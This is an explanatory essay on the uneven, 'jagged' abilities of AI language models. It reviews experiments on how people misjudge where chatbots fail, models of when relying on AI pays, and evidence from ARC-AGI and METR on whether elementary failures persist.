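The image of a frontier comes from a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues first reported in 2023 in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Some consultants worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and an introduction to writing prompts. Eighteen of the tasks involved inventing a product and planning its launch. The researchers chose another task, a business case that required combining a spreadsheet with interviews, because GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong.

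On the product tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that was over 40% higher in quality. Business Data Solutions' summary, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), reports that 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the right answer on the business case, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4, an average difference of 19 percentage points.

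Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023) reported that these highly skilled workers struggled to tell what AI could and couldn't do well. The scores alone don't establish that, because some consultants may have believed that GPT-4 could handle the case, while others may have accepted its answer without thinking about its abilities, much as Skitka's students followed their aid. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and a single hand-picked case can't show how often consultants cross the frontier in their normal work. To find out whether people misjudge where the frontier lies, researchers have to ask them what they expect.

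### From hard problems to easy ones

A reasonable person might form her expectations like this:

1. Among people, someone who solves hard problems can solve easy ones.
2. This system solves hard problems.
3. So it can solve easy ones.

People usually learn the easy parts of a subject on the way to the hard parts, so a student who can do algebra can almost certainly count. The same inference holds for a language model only if its abilities go together in the way a person's do, and nothing about its training guarantees that. Mineault and colleagues argue that models lack some of the mental processes behind human performance, and that our intuitions about how their abilities carry over from task to task are badly wrong as a result.

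Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, express the first premise mathematically. In their Ability Model, each person has a single level of ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. They add a condition that makes success on a hard task especially good evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy task especially good evidence of low ability. Designers of school tests use models of this kind to score pupils.

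Suppose a strong pupil gets 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak pupil gets 70% and 10% right. A teacher finds an unsigned answer that either of them might equally well have written:

| The answer is | Strong pupil would do this | Weak pupil would do this | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, on a hard question | 60% | 10% | Strong pupil, 6 to 1 |
| Right, on an easy question | 90% | 70% | Strong pupil, 1.3 to 1 |
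| Wrong, on an easy question | 10% | 30% | Weak pupil, 3 to 1 |
| Wrong, on a hard question | 40% | 90% | Weak pupil, 2.3 to 1 |

When one of the two pupils answers a hard question correctly, the teacher can expect whoever wrote the answer to get about 87% of easy questions right. Her inference is sound because the pupils differ along a single scale.

In August 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for the adults. But it missed about 20% of the questions at every level of difficulty, a pattern none of the adults showed. How hard a question was for adults explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results.

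The researchers don't claim that newer models produce the same flat line, but the inference can fail without one. Even when a model gets nearly all easy questions right, people will still misjudge how it handles the few it misses, such as whether to drive a car across the street to get new tyres fitted.

### Right on average, wrong about where

Dreyfuss and Raux then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance on these questions, and another 222 to predict the performance of a randomly chosen person. Participants earned money for accurate predictions. The average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to its real score. But people expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and about 65% of the hardest, when it actually got around 80% of both right.

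For every 10 points harder a question was for humans, participants' predictions of ChatGPT's success fell by 3.2 points. Its actual success rate fell by about one point, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from no change. Predictions for a person fell by 6.5 points, so participants expected difficulty to affect ChatGPT about half as much as a human. Part of that gap probably comes from a belief that machines are generally good at mathematics. Among the participants who were most optimistic about other people's mathematics, predictions for a person fell with difficulty at almost exactly the same rate as predictions for ChatGPT.

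The researchers also showed participants one of ChatGPT's answers and recorded how their predictions changed. As the Ability Model implies, a right answer raised people's confidence in ChatGPT more if the question was hard, and a wrong answer lowered it more if the question was easy. The effect on confidence differed between very hard and very easy questions by about 13 points after a right answer and about 5 points after a wrong one.

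This part of the experiment doesn't directly test whether people infer success on easy problems from success on hard ones, because participants always had to predict performance on a hard question. A right answer to one hard question may have raised their expectations for another simply because the two were similar. The wrong answers are better evidence, because a mistake on a hard question lowered expectations for the next hard question less than a mistake on an easy one did. If participants had judged by similarity, the mistake on the hard question should have lowered their expectations more.

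*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted which options GPT-4o would pick on a user's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to what people choose than to what GPT-4o chose. People seem to expect an AI to resemble a human in its preferences as well as in which tasks are hard for it.

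### What one answer suggests about the next

Mathematics questions vary along an obvious scale of difficulty, but most people use chatbots for many unrelated things. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people generalize across subjects. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments about questions from 79 tasks, including law, chemistry, arithmetic and tracking players' positions in a football match.

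For most pairs of questions, an AI's answer to one didn't change people's confidence in its answer to the other. Few people think that knowing about a television sitcom has any bearing on arithmetic, so they don't treat an AI's ability as a single quantity. When people did revise their confidence, they did so in similar ways, and the researchers could train BERT, a small language model, to predict fairly well which pairs would lead to a change. BERT's predictions also suggest the asymmetry that Dreyfuss and Raux describe. A right answer to a basic question about colour did little for people's confidence on a complex chemistry question, while a wrong answer was more likely to change it.

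These generalizations often failed. Llama-2 70B, a large open model of the time, correctly answered that Hume based morality on sympathy. Seeing this answer made people more confident that it could tell which of two people had done something clearly wrong, but the model got that question wrong. One person had stabbed someone, and the other had taken away his son's games for skipping school.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can do worse in practice because people choose what to use it for. They imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a second that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Suppose a user has ten problems of each type. She quickly learns that the first model is good only for arithmetic, so she uses it only for that and gets ten right answers and no wrong ones. After seeing the second model succeed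 at multivariable calculus, she uses it for everything and gets 20 right answers and ten wrong ones. If a wrong answer harms her more than a right answer helps her, she was better off with the weaker model.

That argument is sound, but the evidence that real models behave this way is thin. The researchers scored eight models on how well people's expectations, as estimated by BERT, matched each model's actual answers. The score gives more weight to wrong answers the surer a user needs to be before relying on a model. These are the results for the strongest model and one of the weakest:

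| How sure the user must be | GPT-4 | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at 50% and 90%, and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But the gap at 99% is only 0.013, and they estimated it from 500 pairs of questions, so it may well be chance.

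That row has a more basic problem. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong, and the formula divides out the number of those questions. People's estimated confidence on them was a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. But the number of errors that get through also depends on how many a model makes, and GPT-4 makes fewer. The figures therefore suggest that people were no better at recognizing which questions GPT-4 would get wrong than which ones Alpaca would, but they don't show that GPT-4 would do more damage.

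### Relying too much and giving up too soon

If people judge an AI as they would judge a person, we would expect them to sometimes use it for tasks it does badly and sometimes not use it for tasks it does well, and Dreyfuss and Raux found both errors.

For the first, they had 117 people make 60 decisions about whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI. Participants found out each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems, which were labelled blue, and 23% of the hard ones, which were labelled green. The AI solved 66% of both kinds. Participants then made a final choice for ten more problems of each colour. The best choice was to give the blue problems to humans and the green ones to the AI.

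Half of the participants dealt with an AI that had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. The others dealt with what the researchers presented as a neutral "black box". At the end, 34% of the chatbot group gave everything to the AI, compared with 15% of the black box group. Only 55% of the chatbot group made the best choice, compared with 73% of the black box group. Even after 60 rounds of feedback, then, a sizeable minority concluded that an AI much better at the hard problems must also be better at the easy ones, and a more human appearance made this more common.

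Overusing the AI lowered the score only slightly. Giving it every task yields an average of 13.2 correct answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best choice and 10.1 for giving every task to humans. The researchers had also picked the success rates to make overuse as likely as possible. Most participants in both groups still chose well. This suggests that people can learn an unhumanlike pattern when someone labels the two kinds of task and reports every result, but chatbot users get neither the labels nor the reports.

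The second experiment used Dewey, a real chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. It sometimes misunderstands a question. Someone who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or a discussion of baby food brands. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux found pairs of real conversations like this, in which parents had rated both answers equally useless but one much less reasonable. They showed 451 parents the reasonable errors and 454 the unreasonable ones.

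Unreasonable errors lowered parents' trust in Dewey 75% more than reasonable ones did. Parents were then offered a choice between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles. Of those who had seen unreasonable errors, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use it, or about six people and 15 people, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in trust.

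Parents who rated Dewey's answers found most of them very useful. A strange mistake therefore drove people away from a good source, though it was little evidence of how often the source was wrong. The same may be true of the car wash question. Someone who sees a chatbot recommend walking there could easily conclude that it is stupid and stop using it for things it does well.

### An experiment that found no extra penalty

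Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected to confirm that mistakes on easy tasks discourage people from relying on an AI tool more than mistakes on hard ones. They had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written prompts. The simplest diagrams were chains of three boxes, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

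Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for each diagram it drew correctly. The computer picked a price at random, and anyone who bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Success rate the bid implies | Success rate seen |
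|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% | 90% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% | 70% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% | 50% |

The implied rate is the bid divided by the 50-cent reward, assuming people were indifferent to risk. As expected, people bid less after seeing more errors. But those who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, compared with 25 cents for those who had seen errors on hard diagrams, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.161).

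This counts against Dreyfuss and Raux, though the data don't rule out a modest effect. The margin of error allows a penalty of up to about three cents for easy mistakes, roughly the same as the penalty for two additional errors. In a survey, easy mistakes also lowered people's expectations of AI more than hard ones did (p = 0.036), but that test was one-sided, and the difference would not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-sided test.

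The average bid could also hide what people learned. A participant who noticed that the tool failed on short chains might have bid less for those and more for complicated diagrams, leaving her average unchanged. The bids for one error seem too low and seem to change only slightly with the error rate, perhaps because participants had to write their own prompts and doubted they could do it well.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that when a tool is uneven, it matters whether its pattern of errors fits what people expect and how clearly they can see that pattern. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people rely on it without trouble because they know what it is for. In their experiment, the errors all fell at one end of a simple scale, so even an unexpected pattern was easy to spot. If this explanation is right, users' inability to see where a chatbot's abilities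 end is a bigger problem than the difference between those abilities and ours. The experiment doesn't test the explanation, because no group saw errors in a pattern that was hard to spot.

The study also doesn't test whether people assume that a tool that succeeds on hard tasks will succeed on easy ones. Every participant had watched the tool attempt both easy and hard diagrams, so nobody had to guess how it did on the easy ones. The assumption is dangerous when someone has seen only the tool's successes on hard tasks.

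### A bridge with uneven spans

Gans, an economist, models what it costs not to know where a system is reliable. He pictures tasks as points along a line, with similar tasks close together. At some points, which he calls knowledge points, the AI has the exact answer. Between them it has to estimate, and its estimates are worst halfway between two points. The model has four main variables:

- *x* is the task, a position on the line.
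- *λ* is the number of knowledge points per unit of length.
- *σ²(x)* is the expected squared error of the AI's answer to task *x*.
- *q* is how much error the user can tolerate. It is low when mistakes are costly or hard to catch.

For a task between two knowledge points, the error depends on how far away each of them is:

σ²(x) = (distance to the left point × distance to the right point) / length of the gap

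Averaged over a whole gap, this is one sixth of the gap's length. Using the AI for a task is worth 1 − σ²(x)/q, and doing without it is worth 0. The user should therefore rely on the AI whenever σ²(x) is less than q, but she doesn't know σ²(x) for the task in front of her.

Gans compares the line to a bridge whose planks sag more the longer the span. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, so a test that took the same number of questions from each span would give an average error of 5/6, or 0.83. If *q* is 1, the AI looks worth using, with an average value of +0.17. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans. Her average error is 0.2 × 2/6 + 0.8 × 8/6 = 1.13, so the AI is worth −0.13 to her and she should leave it alone. (Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains why passengers wait longer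 for buses than the average gap in the timetable would suggest.)

Knowing where the spans are changes the result:

| The user relies on the AI for | Share of tasks | Average value per task |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | −0.13 |
| Nothing | 0% | 0 |
| Tasks on the short spans | 20% | +0.13 |
| Every task with an error below *q* | 43% | +0.24 |
| Tasks on the long spans | 80% | −0.27 |

The fourth user does better than the third because she also uses the system at the ends of the long spans, where a knowledge point is near. A system that is harmful when people use it for everything can be valuable to someone who knows its weak spots.

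The last row, which Gans doesn't discuss, shows a user whose map is reversed. She loses twice as much as someone with no map. People who judge a chatbot by what humans find difficult are using a map like hers, though the results from Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that for ChatGPT's mathematics it was closer to useless than to reversed. Using a useless map is no better than choosing tasks at random, but it may make the user feel she is choosing carefully.

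If a new version of the AI has twice as many knowledge points, the spans shrink to 1 metre and 4 metres, the average error halves to 0.57, and using the AI for everything has a value of +0.43. But the user still spends 80% of her time on the longer spans, and if she responds to the improvement by trusting the AI with work in which she can tolerate only half as much error, the value falls back to −0.13. In the general version, where knowledge points fall at random, the average task lies in a gap twice as long as the average gap. Using the AI for everything is then worthwhile only if *q* is at least 1/(3*λ*).

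The model shows only that a good average score and frequent bad surprises can coexist. It assumes that tasks are spread evenly along the line, but real users ask many common questions, and developers probably have the most training text about those. If so, users spend most of their time on short spans, and their experience could be better than a test score suggests. It could also be worse than the score suggests for a specialist whose questions are all unusual.

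According to Gans, a user can learn the map by trial and error fairly quickly if her work is narrow and repetitive, but only slowly if it is open-ended, because she learns little about distant tasks from each result. A cautious user also faces what Gans calls the abstention trap. She gets feedback only on tasks she gives to the AI, so if she has stopped using it for some kind of work, she won't find out when a later version becomes good at it. A parent who gave up on Dewey after the answer about baby food wouldn't find out even if an update fixed the fault the next day.

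## Whether the gap is a lasting property of AI systems

What users learn about where a chatbot fails may not stay true. Checking even the easy parts of an answer is a sensible habit if expert answers and elementary mistakes will always come together. If the mistakes are a passing stage, the habit will take as much time as before but catch fewer of them each year.

The case for expecting the gap to last has four steps:

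1. Every generation of AI systems so far has combined expert results with elementary failures.
2. The failures come from how the systems learn, not from facts that they happen to lack.
3. More scale and more training leave that cause in place.
4. So the gap will last.

Premise 1 looks true. MYCIN could name the antibiotic for cholera but left out fluids, and GPT-4 could not reliably count the sisters of Alice's brother. Bengio and colleagues reviewed the leading systems of early 2026 and still called their capabilities "jagged". These systems had trouble reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks, and a pop-up advertisement on a website could derail a task. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

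But researchers look for such failures and publish the ones they find. If they search hard enough, they will find some in every generation of systems, even if failures become ten times rarer with each generation. Premise 1 is therefore weak evidence about the future unless premises 2 and 3 are also true.

The conclusion is ambiguous too, because "the gap will last" can mean at least three things:

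- **This failure will last.** Chatbots will go on recommending a walk to the car wash.
- **This kind of failure will last.** Chatbots will go on overlooking conditions that a question leaves unstated.
- **Some failure will always remain.** Whatever AI systems learn to do, people will be able to find an easy task that the best of them fail.

The claim about the car wash is already false for some models, since Claude Opus 4.6 recommended driving in all of Wunderlich's runs. The claim that some failure will always remain is almost impossible to refute, because nobody can test every easy task, and it matters little in practice if the remaining failures are rare enough. Most of the disagreement is about whether particular kinds of failure will persist.

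### Learning only what the task rewards

Researchers studying a large model rarely know which intermediate results a task requires, or whether the model computes them. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) therefore trained very small neural networks on an invented game in which he knew both.

The game is a series of boards. Each board has four weights, and each weight sits in one of five slots. Only the total weight in the first slot matters. A total of 12 or less makes the board low, 24 or more makes it high, and anything in between makes it neutral. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it alone. The switch sets the odds for the next board:

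| Switch | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The network sees the weights on one board after another and has to predict these odds. Nobody tells it about totals or switches. A person who understood the game would add up the first slot and remember the last board that wasn't neutral.

On average the networks were nearly perfect. Their predictions differed from the true odds by less than 0.0003 bits, when the pass mark was 0.01. But Tsiokos also tested them on sequences he had constructed, such as a high board followed by up to eight neutral ones. On the worst of these, the error was about 0.25 by a measure that adds up the differences between the predicted and the true odds and halves the sum. The two rows of the table are exactly that far apart:

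½ × (|1/2 − 1/4| + |1/4 − 1/4| + |1/4 − 1/2|) = 1/4

At its worst, a network did about as badly as it would have with the switch in the wrong position. In ordinary play, eight neutral boards in a row come up about once in 65,000 tries, so failing on such a run would hardly affect the average.

Tsiokos then looked for the totals inside the networks. A simple classifier could recover the total of the first slot from a network's internal numbers 97% to 98% of the time, but the totals of the other slots only 5% to 10% of the time. The networks had learned the part of the addition they needed for their predictions. In a later round of experiments, the boards they misread clustered near the cut-offs of 12 and 24, where a small error in the total puts a board in the wrong category.

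This is good evidence that premise 2 can be true of a learning system. The networks were given all of the weights, so they lacked no facts, yet training on predictions alone taught them the underlying sums only unevenly. But the same experiments raise a problem for premise 3. When Tsiokos supplied the exact totals, with a separate input for each possible value, the networks misread at most two of the 24,435 possible boards. When he supplied the same totals as plain numbers, they misread between 10 and 317. Some wrong predictions remained even with exact totals, but changing the networks' input removed most of the misreadings.

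His networks had layers of 16 and 32 units, and he trained each version three times on one kind of game. He says that whether the same holds in larger systems is "a test to run". The result shows how jagged competence can arise, but it does not show that it arises this way in a chatbot.

### Thinking that leaves no text behind

Mineault and colleagues propose a cause of the gap at the scale of real models. They use the term "cognitive dark matter" for mental processes that shape what people do but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. For example, a programmer writing a chess app might try a few positions, notice that one is illegal and replace it. The finished code contains no record of the check, so a model that learns from the code gets no example of the habit of checking.

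Mineault and colleagues' list of such processes includes metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, inferring the best explanation, emotional intelligence, and social and common-sense reasoning. When they asked Claude Code, a programming agent, to build their chess app, it persisted with an approach that kept failing instead of using software it had already imported, which could have checked whether each position was legal. They also surveyed the tests that leading companies publish with new models and found that few measure the processes on the list, so the companies may not notice the deficits.

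This supports premise 2, but Mineault and colleagues don't accept the conclusion. They think developers could close much of the gap by training models on records of how people think, such as eye movements, brain activity and recordings of people thinking aloud. If they are right, developers can remove the cause of the gap by training on different kinds of data, but not by adding more of the same.

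The hypothesis is hard to test. If a failure persists, one can attribute it to dark matter, and if it disappears, one can say that the training data must have contained the missing process after all. The published list helps, because Mineault and colleagues named particular weak spots in advance. If the hypothesis is right, models should do badly in an unfamiliar game without instructions, for example, because a player has to work out the rules and abandon ideas that fail. In May 2026 models did very badly at such games, but by September the best model did well.

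### What the sceptics claim

Melanie Mitchell, who studies artificial intelligence and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a broader version of premise 2 in The Yale Review, writing that the inconsistency of AI systems arguably results from the intrinsic limitations of LLMs. People seek out information, act on the world and care what happens, while an LLM learns by predicting the next word. She concludes that any internal models of the world these systems have are unlike ours, and notes that the strange failures have persisted as the systems have progressed. But she also describes smoothing out the uneven abilities as a challenge that researchers must meet, which implies that she does not think it impossible.

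In 2022, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning made a stronger claim: "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". This claim covers only systems trained "on language alone". Mitchell points out that post-training and the software around chatbots have made them more than language models. Many models now also handle images. Even if LeCun and Browning are right about systems trained only on text, it does not follow that these newer systems will keep failing.

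Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote Kocijan and colleagues' paper on the defeat of the Winograd test, has long argued that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training examples. He wants developers to combine them with explicit symbols and rules. He, too, objects to a way of building AI, so his argument implies a lasting gap only if developers keep building AI that way.

Some optimists acknowledge the gap. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that a network that learns to predict text accurately also learns about the world and about people's hopes and motivations. In 2025 he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing". The two views are compatible, but the second is close to premise 2, even though Sutskever does not generally doubt what prediction can teach.

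Mitchell recounts several failed forecasts about AI. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would do any work a man can do within 20 years. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that it was obvious deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years, and there is now a shortage of radiologists. These failures are a reason to distrust confident timelines, but they don't show that a particular weakness is permanent.

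### Tests that people could pass and machines couldn't

Premise 3 is the easiest to check, because some tests have stayed the same while the models changed. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of artificial general intelligence (AGI), uses tasks that people can do without special knowledge and that current AI systems fail. AGI here means a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

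Its second test, ARC-AGI-2, consists of visual puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62% of 13,405 recorded human attempts succeeded, with a median time of 2.2 minutes. Leading AI systems scored under 5% when the test came out in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's ARC Prize competition reached 24% on a private set of puzzles.

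In July 2026, Margondai and colleagues still cited ARC-AGI-2 as one of the more durable examples of human advantage. That same month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on it, according to *Results*, ARC Prize's running table of scores.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by experiment. The score depends on both finishing and using few actions. For comparison, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

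The models' scores were very low at first. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often identified correctly what one action did but failed to work out the general rule. They sometimes mistook a game for another one from their training data, and beating a level did not necessarily teach them how the game worked. We would expect these failures if premise 2 is true, because the models were fitting familiar patterns to an unfamiliar game.

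Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%:

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | – | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 95.0% | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact notes, using its own shorthand for the objects, rules and planned moves. This is roughly what GPT-5.5 had been unable to do. Unless OpenAI trained Astra on the kind of records that Mineault and colleagues want, at least some dark matter seems learnable without them.

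### A score that depends on the note-taking

The 62.7% score comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it selects. In a second harness, the Provider Adapter, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses long conversations instead of leaving the model to manage them. Astra scored 99.9% with that harness. At its highest effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

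The two figures measure different things, and only the Standard one is comparable across companies. By November, *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 97% or more, but its entry for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter score, so those figures are probably not comparable with 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the benchmark supports the lower figure.

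The difference between the harnesses is as relevant to the persistence argument as either score, because it suggests that much of what looked like an inability to learn games was difficulty keeping notes. The same model played the same games with both harnesses. With the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort it used, and it did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). With the other harness, it never scored below 96.7%.

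OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* makes a similar complaint about the testing of GPT-5.6 Sol. Once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness discarded the oldest messages, so the model lost what it had observed early in the game. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but a person who kept forgetting the first hour would also play badly. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that performance depends so heavily on the examples and the prompt that it is hard to prove a system can't do something. A low score therefore may not show a permanent limit.

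Still, it is not very reassuring that a model's competence depends so much on the software around it. People can remember what happened ten moves ago without such support. A user who reads about the 99.9% figure may also be using a product that manages memory differently.

### Has training fixed the kind or only the examples?

Defenders of premise 3 could reply that once a failure becomes famous, developers can train on similar examples, which removes the failure but not its cause. They might cite Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved the published Alice puzzle nearly every time but did much worse on a related unpublished puzzle.

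There is some evidence that training on similar puzzles contributed to Claude Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed the model after the test's format had become public. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the company has not explained the gain, but training on similar puzzles is a plausible reason. Guanghan Ning, who maintains a private set of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on those games than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with familiar mechanics, Opus 5 wrote down the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined its rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this looks like the result of training on similar games, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

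This is the right sort of evidence, but one unusual game is not enough to support a conclusion. ARC Prize's own tests provide stronger evidence. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. Both tests require working out unstated rules, and a person who can solve the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles can usually be expected to make some progress in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but the model's skill barely carried over. The same pattern still appears in smaller models. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

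Astra did well on both, so the pattern need not last. It is much harder to say whether Astra would also do well on whatever comes after ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize stresses that the games are tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals, and that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. The games also provide little evidence of whether a model notices unstated conditions, such as the need to have the car at the car wash. On everyday questions of that type, the best model in BrainBench was right 80.3% of the time in March 2026, and there is no later score for comparison.

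*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 300 papers and finds the same weaknesses under many different methods, including fragile multi-step reasoning and poor performance on material unlike the training data. This is some evidence that a kind of failure can persist after systems stop failing on particular examples of it. But the surveyed papers run only to 2025, and ARC scores rose sharply in 2026.

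### People fail too

One objection is that the comparison overstates how well people do. More than a quarter of Rapidata's participants chose to walk to the car wash. People working alone got over half of Shaw and Nave's trick questions wrong, and 38% of the recorded human attempts at ARC-AGI-2 puzzles failed. When ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3, it means that people have solved each game, not that each person can solve them all.

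The objection is right that a single model should be compared with a typical person, and by that standard several of the gaps in this literature are smaller than they look. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, well above the 62% success rate of human attempts, though the two figures count attempts slightly differently.

The fact that people also make mistakes doesn't eliminate the gap, however. People often get questions wrong that others recognise as tricky, such as the price of the bat and the ball. They rarely write a working program with hundreds of lines of code and then fill it with impossible chess positions. Elementary errors cause the most trouble when the source's other work gives no reason to expect them, and a human error rate of 30% on puzzles doesn't make a chatbot's errors easier to anticipate.

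### Are the critics moving the target?

Another complaint is that sceptics change the test whenever a machine passes it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary from July 2026, describes a standard that rules out AGI until models have saturated every version of ARC-AGI, and perhaps even after that. Two months later, Astra scored 99.9% with one of the harnesses, and ARC Prize responded that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that evidence for calling Astra AGI was lacking.

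In fairness to ARC Prize, it said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its stated aim is to measure the remaining gap, so it has to write a new test whenever models master the old one. This is a problem for premise 1, because a series of tests designed around what machines still can't do will open with a low machine score each time. These opening scores show that a gap exists, but not whether it is shrinking.

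How long each test stays difficult for AI systems is a better guide. The Winograd test stayed difficult for most of a decade, until a system reached 90% in 2019. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from under 5% to over 90% in less than two years, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 62.7% in about six months. The tests differ too much for a trend line, and companies now put far more effort into beating them. Still, if a strong form of premise 3 were true, one would expect scores on at least one of these tests to have stayed low.

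Sceptics could avoid the charge by saying in advance what would change their minds. A fair prediction might be that models will keep doing worse than typical people on questions that depend on unstated conditions, when those questions are new and written after the models' release. This would cover a kind of failure rather than a famous example, and a good enough model could refute it.

### Ability and reliability

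Tests such as these measure what a system can do, but people who rely on it also need to know how often it succeeds. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures both using tasks, mostly in software, ranked by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

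Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that the best systems had a 50% horizon of just over two hours and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. By August, Mineault and colleagues were citing a 50% horizon of 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, compared with four minutes for GPT-4. That is a 240-fold increase in a little over three years.

A simple model explains why the two horizons are so far apart. Suppose a task consists of *n* steps, a single mistake ruins it, and each step succeeds with probability *p*:

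chance of success = *p*ⁿ

If *p*, the chance of success at each step, is 99%, the chance of completing the whole task falls to 80% after 22 steps and to 50% after 69. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon. Someone who needs to be 99% sure of success can allow only one step. In this model, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

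Mineault and colleagues calculate that the ratio between the two horizons was about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, as the simple model predicts, and has been about 0.2 from GPT-4 to Mythos. They regard the lower ratio as an improvement because it implies that systems become less likely to fail once they get through the early part of a task. They put the human ratio at 0.04.

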